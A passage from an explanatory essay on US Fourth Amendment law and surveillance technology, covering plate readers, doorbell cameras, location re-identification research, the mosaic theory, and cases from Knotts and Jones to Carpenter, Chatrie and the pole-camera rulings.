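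Bankston and Soltani used their figures to argue for a legal rule that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They built on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that high costs can protect people much as a legal right does. When following someone takes five agents, police save it for important cases. If the cost falls sharply, that protection disappears unless the law replaces it. To the objection that the rule punishes police for being efficient, Bankston and Soltani replied that they welcomed efficiency but not a radical increase in police power without new limits. They admitted that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary.

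### Recording everyone before anyone is a suspect

Police have to choose a car before a GPS tracker can collect anything, but plate readers photograph every car that passes. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* (Slobogin and Brayne, 2023) says that police most commonly use plate readers to store data for possible future investigations. When someone becomes a suspect, officers can look up where that person's car went before they had any reason to watch it, as far back as the retention period allows.

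In four and a half months, Norfolk, Virginia's Flock cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car 475 times and Crystal Arrington's 325 times, or about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day, according to WHRO (2026). Both residents sued the city over the cameras. The Institute for Justice, which represents them, says officials can use the database to "go back in time" and map where people have been. A homeowners association's plate reader collects the same kind of record as the city's cameras.

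An archive also changes the order in which police make decisions. Before assigning five agents to a tail, a department needs a reason that justifies the expense. With an archive, an officer can search the footage first and decide afterwards whether the person is worth investigating.

### Starting from a place or a description

In a reverse search, police start from a place, time or description and look for people who fit it, instead of starting from a known suspect. Slobogin and Brayne give the example of police who find a body and look up license plate readings taken nearby around the time someone left it there. Police can't search this way with a tail or a GPS tracker, because both require a suspect to follow.

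Police can also run reverse searches on data other than video. In The Record's *‘Your Data Will Be Used Against You’*, an interview with the law professor Andrew Ferguson, the reporter recalls that police found a rape suspect by asking Google who had searched for the victim's address. Ferguson describes a further step, in which the search starts with neither a suspect nor a known crime. Software looks through the movements of millions of cars for patterns that it classes as suspicious. Police then stop a flagged car, perhaps for speeding, and use the stop to look for evidence.

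Even without software errors, a reverse search returns mostly people who had nothing to do with the crime. Police can shorten the list by asking who was near several scenes. Suppose a city has 500,000 cars and 5,000 of them pass the scene of each burglary in a series. If the cars moved independently, about 50 would pass both of the first two scenes by chance, and an average of 0.5 would pass all of the first three. Real lists would be longer, because neighbours and commuters share routes.

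Police need only a location and a time to search for cars that were near a burglary, and the same search works for a clinic, a mosque or any other address. Once they have a list of plates, they can look up each car's past movements.

### Old recordings and new software

As long as someone keeps a recording, people can search it with software that did not exist when the camera made it. Video from 2020 is older than CLIP, the model behind many typed searches, but anyone who still has that video can now compute embeddings from it and search it for a red jacket. *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, argued that courts should consider both current technology and foreseeable improvements, including the use of "future algorithms on older data".

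Deletion limits this effect. Flock has usually kept its records for 30 days and now recommends seven, and software improves little in that time. Clips that owners have sent to the police can last much longer, as can data under the five-year agreement in Los Angeles. This effect is probably the smallest of the four for most pooled video today, but it would grow if companies or police kept more video for longer.

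### How few sightings identify a person

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location by the hour, to the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to pick out 95 percent of people from the rest.

Bellovin and colleagues explain the method with three people who travel from Union Square to Washington Square in New York. Those two points don't identify any of them, because all three people passed through both. If one person then goes to the East Village, another to the West Village and the third to Little Italy, one more point is enough to identify each of them. Some points narrow the field more than others, so being on a university campus at 3 a.m. reveals more than being in central Boston on a Friday evening.

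Making the records coarser does surprisingly little to prevent people from being singled out. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of people whose records are unique falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. On a simple reading of that formula, making the records ten times coarser would reduce the share by only about a fifth.

Three or four location points can single out most people even in a dataset of a million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used three months of records from a million people to test some researchers' objection that people look unique only because the datasets are small. One estimate held that four points would single out just 1 percent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. In the study, as the sample grew from 100,000 people to a million, the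 share that three points singled out fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Four points still singled out 98 percent of the million.

They had to use a model to estimate the share for larger populations, and the result was 93 percent for 60 million people and four points. They also proved a lower limit that depends on fewer assumptions. It is only 22 percent for four points, but 87 percent for five. Population size therefore does matter, as in the objection, but its effect is much smaller.

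Fixed-camera video more closely resembles card purchases and plate reader records, which also capture people only at certain places. *Unique in the shopping mall*, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, found that four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of 1.1 million credit card users. *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, by Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), tested a random sample of 100,000 vehicles from a month of plate reader data, which held 260 million records of 14 million vehicles at 516 fixed sites in Guangzhou, China. Five sightings were enough to single out about 90 percent of the sample, even with times rounded to the nearest half-day.

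That figure would be lower for the whole city. Gao and colleagues found that the number of vehicles matching a single sighting grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and their full dataset was 140 times as large as the sample. They also found that consecutive sightings identify a vehicle less well than scattered ones, because many drivers share a stretch of road. Four cameras along one street therefore reveal less than four in different parts of town.

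In these studies, a unique history belongs to one person, but a researcher needs outside information to learn who that person is. Police often have that information. They can look up a plate in the vehicle register, and if a car spends every night on the same street, they have a good idea of where its driver lives.

### When does more data reveal much more?

Bellovin and colleagues tried to find the point at which separate observations become a mosaic. They proposed plotting how accurately software can infer a fact about someone against how long it has tracked them. They would set the legal limit where the curve bends sharply upwards, because each new day of tracking then begins to reveal more than the days before it. They illustrated the method with an invented curve that bends after about 108 hours.

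Their real examples came from a 2012 phone study by Yaniv Altshuler and others. The software's guesses about people's ethnicity hardly improved for five weeks, then became sharply more accurate, and jumped again after about 27 weeks. Its guesses about whether someone was born in America improved markedly at around 20 days, and its guesses about who a person's partner was improved greatly within five days. Only some of the study's accuracy curves showed such sudden improvements.

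The authors also suggested a limit based on accuracy. If the software gives an answer a probability of p, they treat the person as hidden among 1/p possible answers, rounded down. A probability of 40 percent leaves two possibilities (1/0.4 = 2.5). Above 50 percent only one remains, and they would count the guess as a violation of privacy if it concerned something the law protects.

In a blog post about the article, *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), Bellovin drew a tentative line at one week. People's routines repeat weekly, so someone's location today is a good guide to where they will be in seven days. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown whether software could predict visits to, say, a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. The post also mentions criticism from law professor Orin Kerr, who had asked how courts could ever set such a limit.

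The examples support the idea that long tracking can reveal things that short tracking does not, but they do not support a single limit, since the bend came after five days for one question and five weeks for another. Better software would also move the bend, and the paper called for courts to revisit the limit every few years. A more basic difficulty is that a bend shows only how fast the software is learning. Tracking that produces a steadily rising curve, without a bend, could eventually reveal just as much.

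### How doorbell sightings differ from phone records

In these studies, every phone record carried a code for its user and every plate reading a code for its vehicle, so the researchers knew which records belonged together. A doorbell clip of a pedestrian has no such code, so software has to link clips by appearance, and its errors add up. If each of four clips has a 90 percent chance of showing the right person, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is 66 percent. The 95 percent result from phone data therefore doesn't carry over to pedestrians. It is a better guide for cars whose plates the camera can read.

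On the other hand, a doorbell clip is more precise than the phone records that Farzanehfar and colleagues used, which placed a person within about a square kilometre and an hour. A clip places a person at a particular house at a particular second, and may show who was with them.

Doorbells also stay in one place, with gaps between them, and a person may pass one without leaving a usable record. Suppose that someone walks past ten cameras and that each has a 30 percent chance of getting a usable record. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one camera records the person is:

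1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Each camera has a 70 percent chance of missing the person, but the chance that they all do is only 3 percent. The chance of at least four records rises from 35 percent after one walk to 89 percent after two. The same formula applies to one camera over many days. Someone who passes a doorbell camera near a clinic ten times, with the same 30 percent chance of being recorded each time, has a 97 percent chance of appearing in its recordings at least once, if the owner keeps them long enough.

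In practice the chances are not independent, because darkness or heavy rain affects every camera on the street. If bad weather cut each camera's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one record would fall to 40 percent. But the weather changes, and a person who takes the same route every day could be recorded on any of those trips.

Gaps in coverage prevent a complete record. Norfolk has only 75 clusters of plate readers across 66 square miles, according to The Record, and Courthouse News reports that a federal judge found they could not track "the whole of a person's movements". The 97 percent figure measures only whether any record of a journey exists. A few hundred incomplete records could still show someone's routine.

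### Is this only a faster canvass?

Police looked for video long before anyone could search it by typing. After a robbery, detectives with no suspect in mind went door to door, asked shopkeepers for recordings and watched footage of everyone who had passed the cameras. Experienced officers also worked out patterns without software. A former officer told Bellovin and colleagues that visits to the same address on Mondays and Thursdays could reveal where drug dealers made their pick-ups and deliveries.

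A canvass also starts from a place, so this history is a good answer to the worry about searches that do. It also answers the worry about how little work a search takes when the search is small, because the index only saves detectives a few days of watching. It doesn't answer that worry for a search across a city and a month, which no canvass could have covered. A canvass also didn't leave the choice entirely to the police, since each owner heard the request and could refuse. Owners keep that choice with Ring's footage requests but lose it when police search a shared system directly.

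A second defence of retrospective search is that it can expose fewer people to view than live monitoring does. Someone watching a live feed sees everybody who walks by, whether or not anything has happened. After a crime, an officer may look only at clips from the right street and hour, and nobody ever views the rest of the archive. This partly answers the worry about recording people who are not suspects, because most of them lose little if no one looks at their video. But how much it helps depends on the query. A search of two hours of video from 20 cameras involves few people, while a search of the whole archive compares everyone in it with the target. Having an archive also doesn't by itself limit police to searching after a crime.

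Recordings can also clear people. This weighs against the worry about recording everyone, since nobody knows in advance who will need an alibi. Better software could help too, because a future search might find a clip that today's software misses. In the San Diego case, the Flock record that led police to jail Parra was also evidence of his innocence, but it helped him only once someone checked the time.

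An innocent person usually can't run the search, though. Police or the camera's owner decide whether to look for a clip that would help the defence, and Ferguson asks what police do to preserve such evidence when drones record it. If a system deletes its records after seven days, police can reconstruct less of a person's life, but a recording that would have cleared someone arrested two weeks after a crime may also be gone.

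## What is the mosaic theory, and what has the Supreme Court held?

American courts traditionally judge police conduct one step at a time. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls this the sequential approach. In his example, an officer sees expensive stereo equipment in a flat, moves it to find the serial number and writes the number down. A court asks separately whether moving the equipment was a Fourth Amendment search and whether writing down the number was one. If no step in an investigation is a search, the police don't need a warrant, however many steps they take.

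The mosaic theory is the view that a series of police observations can be a Fourth Amendment search when taken together, even if no single one is. The argument runs as follows:

1. A single observation of someone in public is not a search, because anyone on the street could have made it.
2. People reasonably expect that nobody will make all of these observations and join them.
3. Joining them reveals things that no single observation does, such as habits, beliefs and illnesses.
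4. Joining them can therefore intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, which makes it a search.

Orin Kerr, a leading critic of the mosaic theory, gave it this name in a 2010 blog post. The theory concerns police searches. The US government makes a separate "mosaic" argument for keeping harmless-looking documents secret, which is that an enemy could piece them together. The cases on police searches range from a 1983 case about a radio beeper to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned phone records.

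### From a beeper to a GPS tracker

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper inside it. The Court held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads reveals the car's direction, its stops and where it leaves the road to anyone who looks. The defendant objected that this would let the police watch any citizen in the country. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever allowed dragnet surveillance.

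The next important case began in 2004, when a drugs task force in Washington, D.C., came to suspect a nightclub owner, Antoine Jones, and his manager, Lawrence Maynard, of running a large cocaine operation. Investigators got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove, but they violated its terms by installing the tracker a day late and outside the district. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The data linked Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

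The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but the chance of a stranger seeing a whole month of them was "essentially nil". He added that the whole month of trips revealed more than each trip did alone. In his example, an observer learns little about a woman from one visit to a gynaecologist, but much more if she goes to a baby supply shop a few weeks later.

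Ginsburg relied on a 1989 freedom-of-information case in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold people's criminal histories. The convictions were already public, but the justices saw a vast difference between records scattered across courthouses and a computerized summary in one place. The case concerned a disclosure statute, so it supports a constitutional rule about searches only by analogy.

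David Sentelle, a judge on the same court, objected that any number of zeros still adds up to zero. Wilson lists this among the main criticisms of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*. The objection is wrong as a claim about information, because the order and spacing of trips can reveal things that no single trip does. It makes more sense as a claim about rights. If a driver has no constitutional privacy in any one trip, a court using the sequential approach has no privacy interests to add up.

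The Supreme Court heard the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), and all nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Five of them, in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, reasoned that the agents had physically trespassed on the car by installing the tracker. That settled the case without the mosaic theory, but it offered little guidance on tracking that doesn't require installing a device.

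Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, asked instead what people expect of the police. Before computers, following a car for weeks took so much work that police rarely did it, so people reasonably expected them not to. Bankston and Soltani later put figures on this argument about cost. Alito thought that brief tracking, as in *Knotts*, was consistent with the expectation but that four weeks of tracking was not, at least for an ordinary crime. He didn't say where the limit was, only that the police had "surely" crossed it before the four weeks were up.

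Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately. She asked whether people expect the police to collect and combine records of their movements in a way that lets officials learn about their politics, religion and sex lives "more or less at will". Five justices had therefore accepted some version of the theory, but the majority opinion did not adopt it, so lower courts did not have to follow it.

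### Kerr's objections

Kerr sympathized with the aim of keeping police power in balance as technology changes. But he argued that courts would be unable to apply the theory, starting with the question of how long tracking must last to become a search. If 28 days is a search, courts would still have to decide whether 14 days is, or 3.6. A tracker that switches on for one hour a day over 28 days could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. If police follow someone for five days, give up, and return a few years later for three more, a court would have to decide whether that counts as eight days of monitoring.

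Judges would also have to decide which surveillance methods the theory covers. Police can follow someone with phone records, drones, plate readers, street cameras or a team of officers. They can also learn a great deal from card statements or a list of the people someone emails, even if those records contain no locations.

Courts would also have to decide how to group the observations. Suppose that seven days of GPS tracking were a search, and that police used a tracker for six days, phone records for three and a team of officers for one. A court might count ten days or only six. If state and federal investigators each followed the same person for five days, a court might or might not add the two periods together. In a Michigan heroin case, three suspects shared three cars. Police tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. It isn't obvious which of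 the suspects, if any, could complain of a search.

Police also need to know in advance whether to get a warrant. If that depends on how much they collect, they may not find out until a judge reviews the total afterwards. If tracking becomes a search on the seventh day, a court must also decide whether that changes the status of evidence officers found on the second day, before the tracking counted as a search. The warrant itself is hard to draft because it must describe the place to search, and a mosaic covers everywhere the suspect goes.

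The uncertainty also affects whether a defendant who proves that a search was unconstitutional can keep the evidence out of court. Courts generally admit such evidence if the officers acted in good faith, and Kerr pointed out that officers who cross an unclear line may well qualify for this exception.

Kerr proposed instead that courts keep treating each technique as either always a search or never one. His model was *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Court protected a caller in a phone booth from electronic eavesdropping. The "reasonable expectation of privacy" test also comes from that case.

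### How supporters replied

At first, supporters of the theory had few answers to these questions. Kerr quotes one group of scholars who wrote that solving such puzzles "is why we have judges". Others noted that judges already apply vague standards in Fourth Amendment cases. Probable cause, for example, is a matter of judgement. But a vague standard leaves an officer on the sixth day of tracking unsure what to do.

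Christopher Slobogin went further and drafted a statute whose requirements depend on how long the surveillance lasts, using periods such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. A legislature can choose such numbers openly, but a court would have to derive them from a constitutional text that contains none.

David Gray and Danielle Citron, whose work Wilson summarizes, answered that line-drawing problems run through all Fourth Amendment law. Under their proposed test, a court would consider a technology's capabilities, scale and cost to decide whether it could support broad, indiscriminate surveillance if the government could use it freely. If so, every use would be a search. The test largely removes the problems of duration, grouping and advance notice, but it would require a warrant for some brief and harmless uses.

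### Carpenter and the two-step reading

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone records, which the police obtained without any trespass. Officers investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and used court orders, but no warrant, to make phone companies disclose which cell towers his phone had connected to. One company supplied 127 days of records with 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The order to another company covered seven days. The records could only place the phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, but they put Carpenter near the robberies when they happened.

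The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of phone location records is a search. It reasoned that people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Phone companies also keep these records on everyone, so police can trace a person's past movements without having chosen that person as a target in advance.

The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which the Constitution usually doesn't protect the privacy of information a person voluntarily gives to someone else. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), about a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the numbers dialled from a home phone. In *Carpenter*, the Court declined to extend it because a full record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers, and because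 people don't share their location with a phone company in any ordinary sense. Modern life requires a phone, and a phone creates the record automatically.

The majority called its decision narrow. It did not rule on records covering less than seven days, on "tower dumps", which list every phone that used a cell tower during a given period, or on conventional tools such as security cameras. Readers disagreed about whether the majority had adopted the mosaic theory, because it considered the records as a whole but refused to say how many would amount to a search.

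Wilson argued in 2021 that the Court had adopted a new version of the mosaic theory with two steps. A court first asks whether this type of information, if combined, could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. It then asks whether the information in the case did so. The order of the Court's reasoning supports this reading, because the majority discussed what phone records can reveal before it turned to Carpenter's own records. The approach also helps the police, because a court can decide the status of a type of data once for all later cases. But courts still need a numerical threshold at the second step, which raises Kerr's questions about duration again.

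Kerr, too, had proposed a way to apply *Carpenter* without a numerical threshold. Under his "source rule", police conduct a search whenever they learn a fact from a protected type of record, even if it is a single data point. A type of record is protected if nobody could have collected it before the digital age, people create it without a meaningful choice, and it tends to give an intimate portrait of a life. The proposal is close to Gray and Citron's, although Kerr had started from the opposite view of the mosaic theory.

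### The Chatrie case

In May 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses saw him and security cameras recorded him approaching from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not work out who he was. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones present in a given area at a given time.

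Police usually sent geofence warrants to Google because of its Location History feature. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had switched the feature on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The Midlothian warrant covered a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union, an area of about seven hectares that included the church. Google released the data in three steps.

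| Step | What Google gave the police | Period covered | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle, without names | One hour | 19 |
| 2 | Locations inside and outside the circle, without names | Two hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | – | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. The trial judge found the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

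On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that there had been a search. Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan found Google's location records even more revealing than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 locations a day instead of 101. Users also treated them as a personal journal they could consult and edit, much like emails or photos stored with Google.

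### Why two hours was enough

The government mainly argued that police should be able to look at a short period of phone location data without it counting as a search. It said that two hours of data reveal little about a person's life, and that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went there.

Kagan replied that one visit can be private enough, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. The police could also use Google's records to start from such a place, or from a gun show or a political rally, and see who had been there. The Court had also never measured a search by how much it turned up. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes.

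Kagan next addressed the database itself. Rather than tail Chatrie for two hours, police had picked two hours from a record that covered all the others, after they knew which ones mattered. A time limit does little to restrain officials who can choose the hours with hindsight, and Kagan described that choice as more of a practical benefit to them. She called this access to everyone's past movements a "virtual panopticon", after a prison design in which guards can watch any inmate at any moment.

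A grace period would also have raised Kerr's counting problems again. If the limit were six hours, Kagan asked, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would parallel state and federal investigations get twice as much?

The government also cited *Knotts*, which held that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper to follow a car for hours. Kagan distinguished that case because the beeper was a rudimentary tool and the car had stayed on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors with its owner. The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but argued that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that the legal status of a search can't depend on what it turns up, because the police can't know that in advance.

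The case for a grace period is strongest when the place is public and the time is short, as at a bank during a robbery. The Midlothian data shows how quickly a search can exceed those limits. The second step tracked people outside the circle and recorded trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

### The third-party doctrine

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. A phone works without Location History, and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. The Supreme Court rejected this argument too. Google repeatedly prompted people to enable the feature and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but didn't say in the prompt how often it would record their location or that police might get the data.

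Kagan also doubted that courts could base a constitutional right on how many people use a feature. The government had said that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of account holders used it. That approach would require courts to track the popularity of every app. Almost everything on a smartphone, including email and calendars, requires some choice by the user, so little on a phone would be protected if users gave up their constitutional protection with each choice.

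The law professor Daniel Solove concludes on his blog, TeachPrivacy (2026), that the Court is close to abandoning the third-party doctrine. He notes that phone calls and bank accounts were also indispensable when the Court decided *Smith* and *Miller*. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* treats *Chatrie* as a modest extension of *Carpenter*, but agrees that the Court has never fully explained why bank records differ from location records. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law, so lower courts still have to decide whether a new type of record is more like the records in those cases or the ones in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

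### The separate opinions

Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan but would also have held that the police violated the Fourth Amendment. The warrant let officers choose whose movements to follow at the second step and whose names to obtain at the third, without criteria or further approval from a judge. According to Jackson, the officers first asked for the extra data and the account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

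Gorsuch would have dropped the *Katz* test because the Constitution doesn't mention expectations of privacy and judges have no reliable way to identify them. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "papers, and effects", and Gorsuch considered Chatrie's location records to be effects, or personal property. Google's terms described the information as the user's own, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. He didn't give it up by storing it with Google, just as a driver doesn't give up a car by handing the keys to a valet.

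Gorsuch also asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two was a search when having an officer tail him for just as long would not have been. Kagan's best answer is that the database let police recover past hours, which an officer tailing someone can't do. This explains the result, but it means that Chatrie was protected because of what the police could have looked at as well as what they did look at.

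Alito wrote the main dissent. In its first part, which Clarence Thomas joined, he argued that the Court should not have taken the case because the good-faith exception would almost certainly defeat Chatrie anyway. He added that Google could no longer answer such warrants because it had moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025.

On the constitutional question, Alito compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips under a contract. He argued that in the country's first century, a traveller could not have objected to an order for those records. He also thought the case differed from *Carpenter* because the period was short, the circle centred on a credit union open to the public, and Chatrie had agreed to the collection.

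Alito's hardest question for the majority was where its rule stops. Card payments can also reveal visits to a clinic or donations to a church, yet police need no warrant for bank records. He predicted that the warrant requirement might spread to all digital surveillance. Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of the dissent that applied earlier cases, but not its criticism of the Court for taking this one. She wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* and would have found that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

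### What the Court left open

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether the police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant described the search precisely enough. The Court also left room for searches without a warrant in emergencies.

Chatrie's broadest argument is that no geofence warrant can be valid. To find 19 phones, Google had to check the records of every Location History user. Chatrie compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might hold contraband. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has accepted a similar argument and regards geofence warrants as modern general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. Just Security notes that this reasoning would also rule out tower dumps and other reverse searches. If Chatrie loses this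 argument, police can continue such searches with a judge's approval.

Warrants may not be hard to get. Solove cites a study that found that judges eventually approve 98 percent of warrant applications, more than 93 percent of them on the first submission, and spend a median of three minutes reviewing each one. The figures don't show how many applications should have been rejected, or how many weak requests the police never made because they would have had to explain them to a judge.

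One day after *Chatrie*, the Court also set aside geofence rulings by the Eleventh Circuit and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals and told both courts to reconsider, according to Mealey's' *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the Midlothian warrant by early December 2026. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects the good-faith exception to apply to Chatrie, so he would gain nothing from his victory. Carpenter lost under the same exception. *Chatrie* still matters for future searches because many other apps collect location data that police could request.

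### What Chatrie does to the mosaic theory

Kagan's opinion doesn't mention the mosaic theory. It makes the theory unnecessary for phone location, because police conduct a search whenever they demand any amount of this data from a company. Courts no longer have to count the days or decide which observations to group, and officers know before they ask that they normally need a warrant. The Court treated a technique as always a search, an approach Kerr had recommended in 2012. But Kerr took the government's side in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

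The Supreme Court did keep the idea behind the theory. Two hours of movements around a credit union may reveal very little, but Kagan protected them partly because of everything else the database held. The question is now how much the police could have taken, rather than how much they took. For phone location, only the first of the two steps that Wilson found in *Carpenter* still matters, which is whether this type of data could expose a person's life if someone pieced it together.

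This reasoning could make a large difference for a pooled private camera network. An officer who retrieves one doorbell clip would never need a warrant under a rule based on the amount of footage taken, but retrieving that clip could count as a search under a rule based on the database it came from. The officer would have picked it from an archive covering thousands of people over a month.

*Chatrie* does not go that far. Kagan stated the holding in terms of phone location, and several of her reasons fit phones much better than cameras. People carry their phones everywhere, including into private places, and Google's users consulted their location records as their own. Solove reads the decision as confirming that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even in public, but Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the car in that case never left public roads. Kerr's question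 about which tools count therefore remains, and it matters more now because police will normally need a warrant for even a two-hour search of any database that courts treat like Google's.

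## Does the theory reach cameras that see only public places?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether police need a warrant to film a public place for months or to combine recordings from many street cameras. Its decisions on phone location support arguments on both sides. *Carpenter* did not restrict conventional tools such as security cameras, and *Chatrie* relied partly on the fact that phones follow their owners indoors, which a street camera can't do.

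Other passages in *Chatrie* fit cameras fairly well. The Supreme Court noted that *Carpenter* protected the whole of a person's movements, even though many of them were in public. It also said that Google's records let police look back at any place they later take an interest in, as if they had been watching it all along. An archive of street video lets them do the same for every place within view of a camera.

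*Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court's New Katz* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarizes John Wrench's argument that older privacy decisions now extend to new situations only where their reasons still fit. On that view, *Knotts* doesn't settle a case about a network of cameras. Wrench works for the Institute for Justice, which represents the two drivers suing Norfolk over its plate readers. Most lower courts have so far given the older decisions more weight than Wrench does.

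### Pole cameras

A pole camera is a police camera fixed to a utility pole and aimed at one place, often a home, for weeks or months. At any given moment it sees only what a passer-by could see, but it stays in place far longer than a passer-by would.

| Case | What the cameras watched | How long | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Tuggle* (Seventh Circuit, 2021) | The outside of a home in Illinois, from three cameras | 18 months | No |
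| *United States v. Moore-Bush* (First Circuit, 2022) | The front of a home in Massachusetts | 8 months | Judges split 3–3 |
| *United States v. Green* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) | The rear of a building in Washington | 2 days | No |
| *People v. Tafoya* (Colorado, 2021) | A home and the area behind its fence | Over 3 months | Yes |
| *Commonwealth v. Mora* (Massachusetts, 2020) | Two suspects' homes | About 5 months and 2 months | Yes, under the state constitution |

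In *Tuggle*, federal agents used the cameras to log more than 100 suspected deliveries of methamphetamine. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, held that agents may watch from a public place what anyone there could see. It found no binding precedent for treating 18 months of watching differently. The cameras showed only what happened outside one house. Agents had to choose that house before the recording began, whereas phone companies keep records on all their customers.

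The judges were uneasy about this result because the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test is circular. As cameras spread, people expect less privacy, and so the Constitution protects less of it. The same worry applies to doorbell cameras, because if a court measures expectations by what neighbours commonly install, 33 million households have already helped to lower them. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tuggle's appeal, which is the starting point of Khabbaz's article *Unmanned Stakeouts*.

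The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, split evenly on this question in *Moore-Bush*. A three-judge panel first ruled for the government. As the Harvard Law Review's *Fourth Amendment Recent Case* (2023) recounts, the panel classed pole cameras with security cameras, so it saw no reason to consider the recordings as a whole. When all six active judges reheard the case, they agreed to admit the evidence but disagreed on why. Three found no search. The other three thought eight months of recording was a search, since no neighbour could watch a house so constantly, but they admitted the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on an earlier ruling.

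In both the Colorado and Massachusetts courts, a majority sided with the defendant. In *Tafoya*, Colorado Springs police ran a camera day and night that could zoom and saw over a six-foot fence into the area around the house. The Colorado Supreme Court held that more than three months of this violated the Fourth Amendment itself. The house in *Mora* had no such fence, but the Massachusetts court thought privacy at home should not depend on whether a person can afford one.

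A less noticed ruling in *Mora* concerns cameras that recorded the suspects away from their homes. The court saw little difference between those brief, occasional recordings and the ones that ordinary security cameras make of anybody walking through a city, and found no search. So even the decisions against the police give more protection to people whose homes are recorded than to people recorded while walking past a camera.

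*Green* is the most recent of the five and the most explicit about software. *D.C.Cir.: Pole camera not governed by mosaic theory*, a post on a Fourth Amendment blog, reproduces the court's reasoning at length. The court noted that other federal appeals courts had consistently refused to apply the mosaic theory to pole cameras, even when the surveillance lasted 50 days, 68 days and, in *Tuggle*, 18 months. It didn't need to rule on surveillance that long, because the footage of Green covered two days and showed him stepping outside twice. The judges added that longer surveillance, with more cameras or with "facial recognition, automated tracking or artificial intelligence", might be a search.

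### Aerial video over Baltimore

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is the strongest precedent for people who want limits on outdoor cameras. In 2020, a contractor flew planes over Baltimore for the police and photographed up to 32 square miles every second. The planes covered about 90 percent of the city for about 12 hours a day, weather permitting, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot, with no visible face or clothing. After a serious crime, analysts could track the dots near the scene to see where they had come from and where they went.

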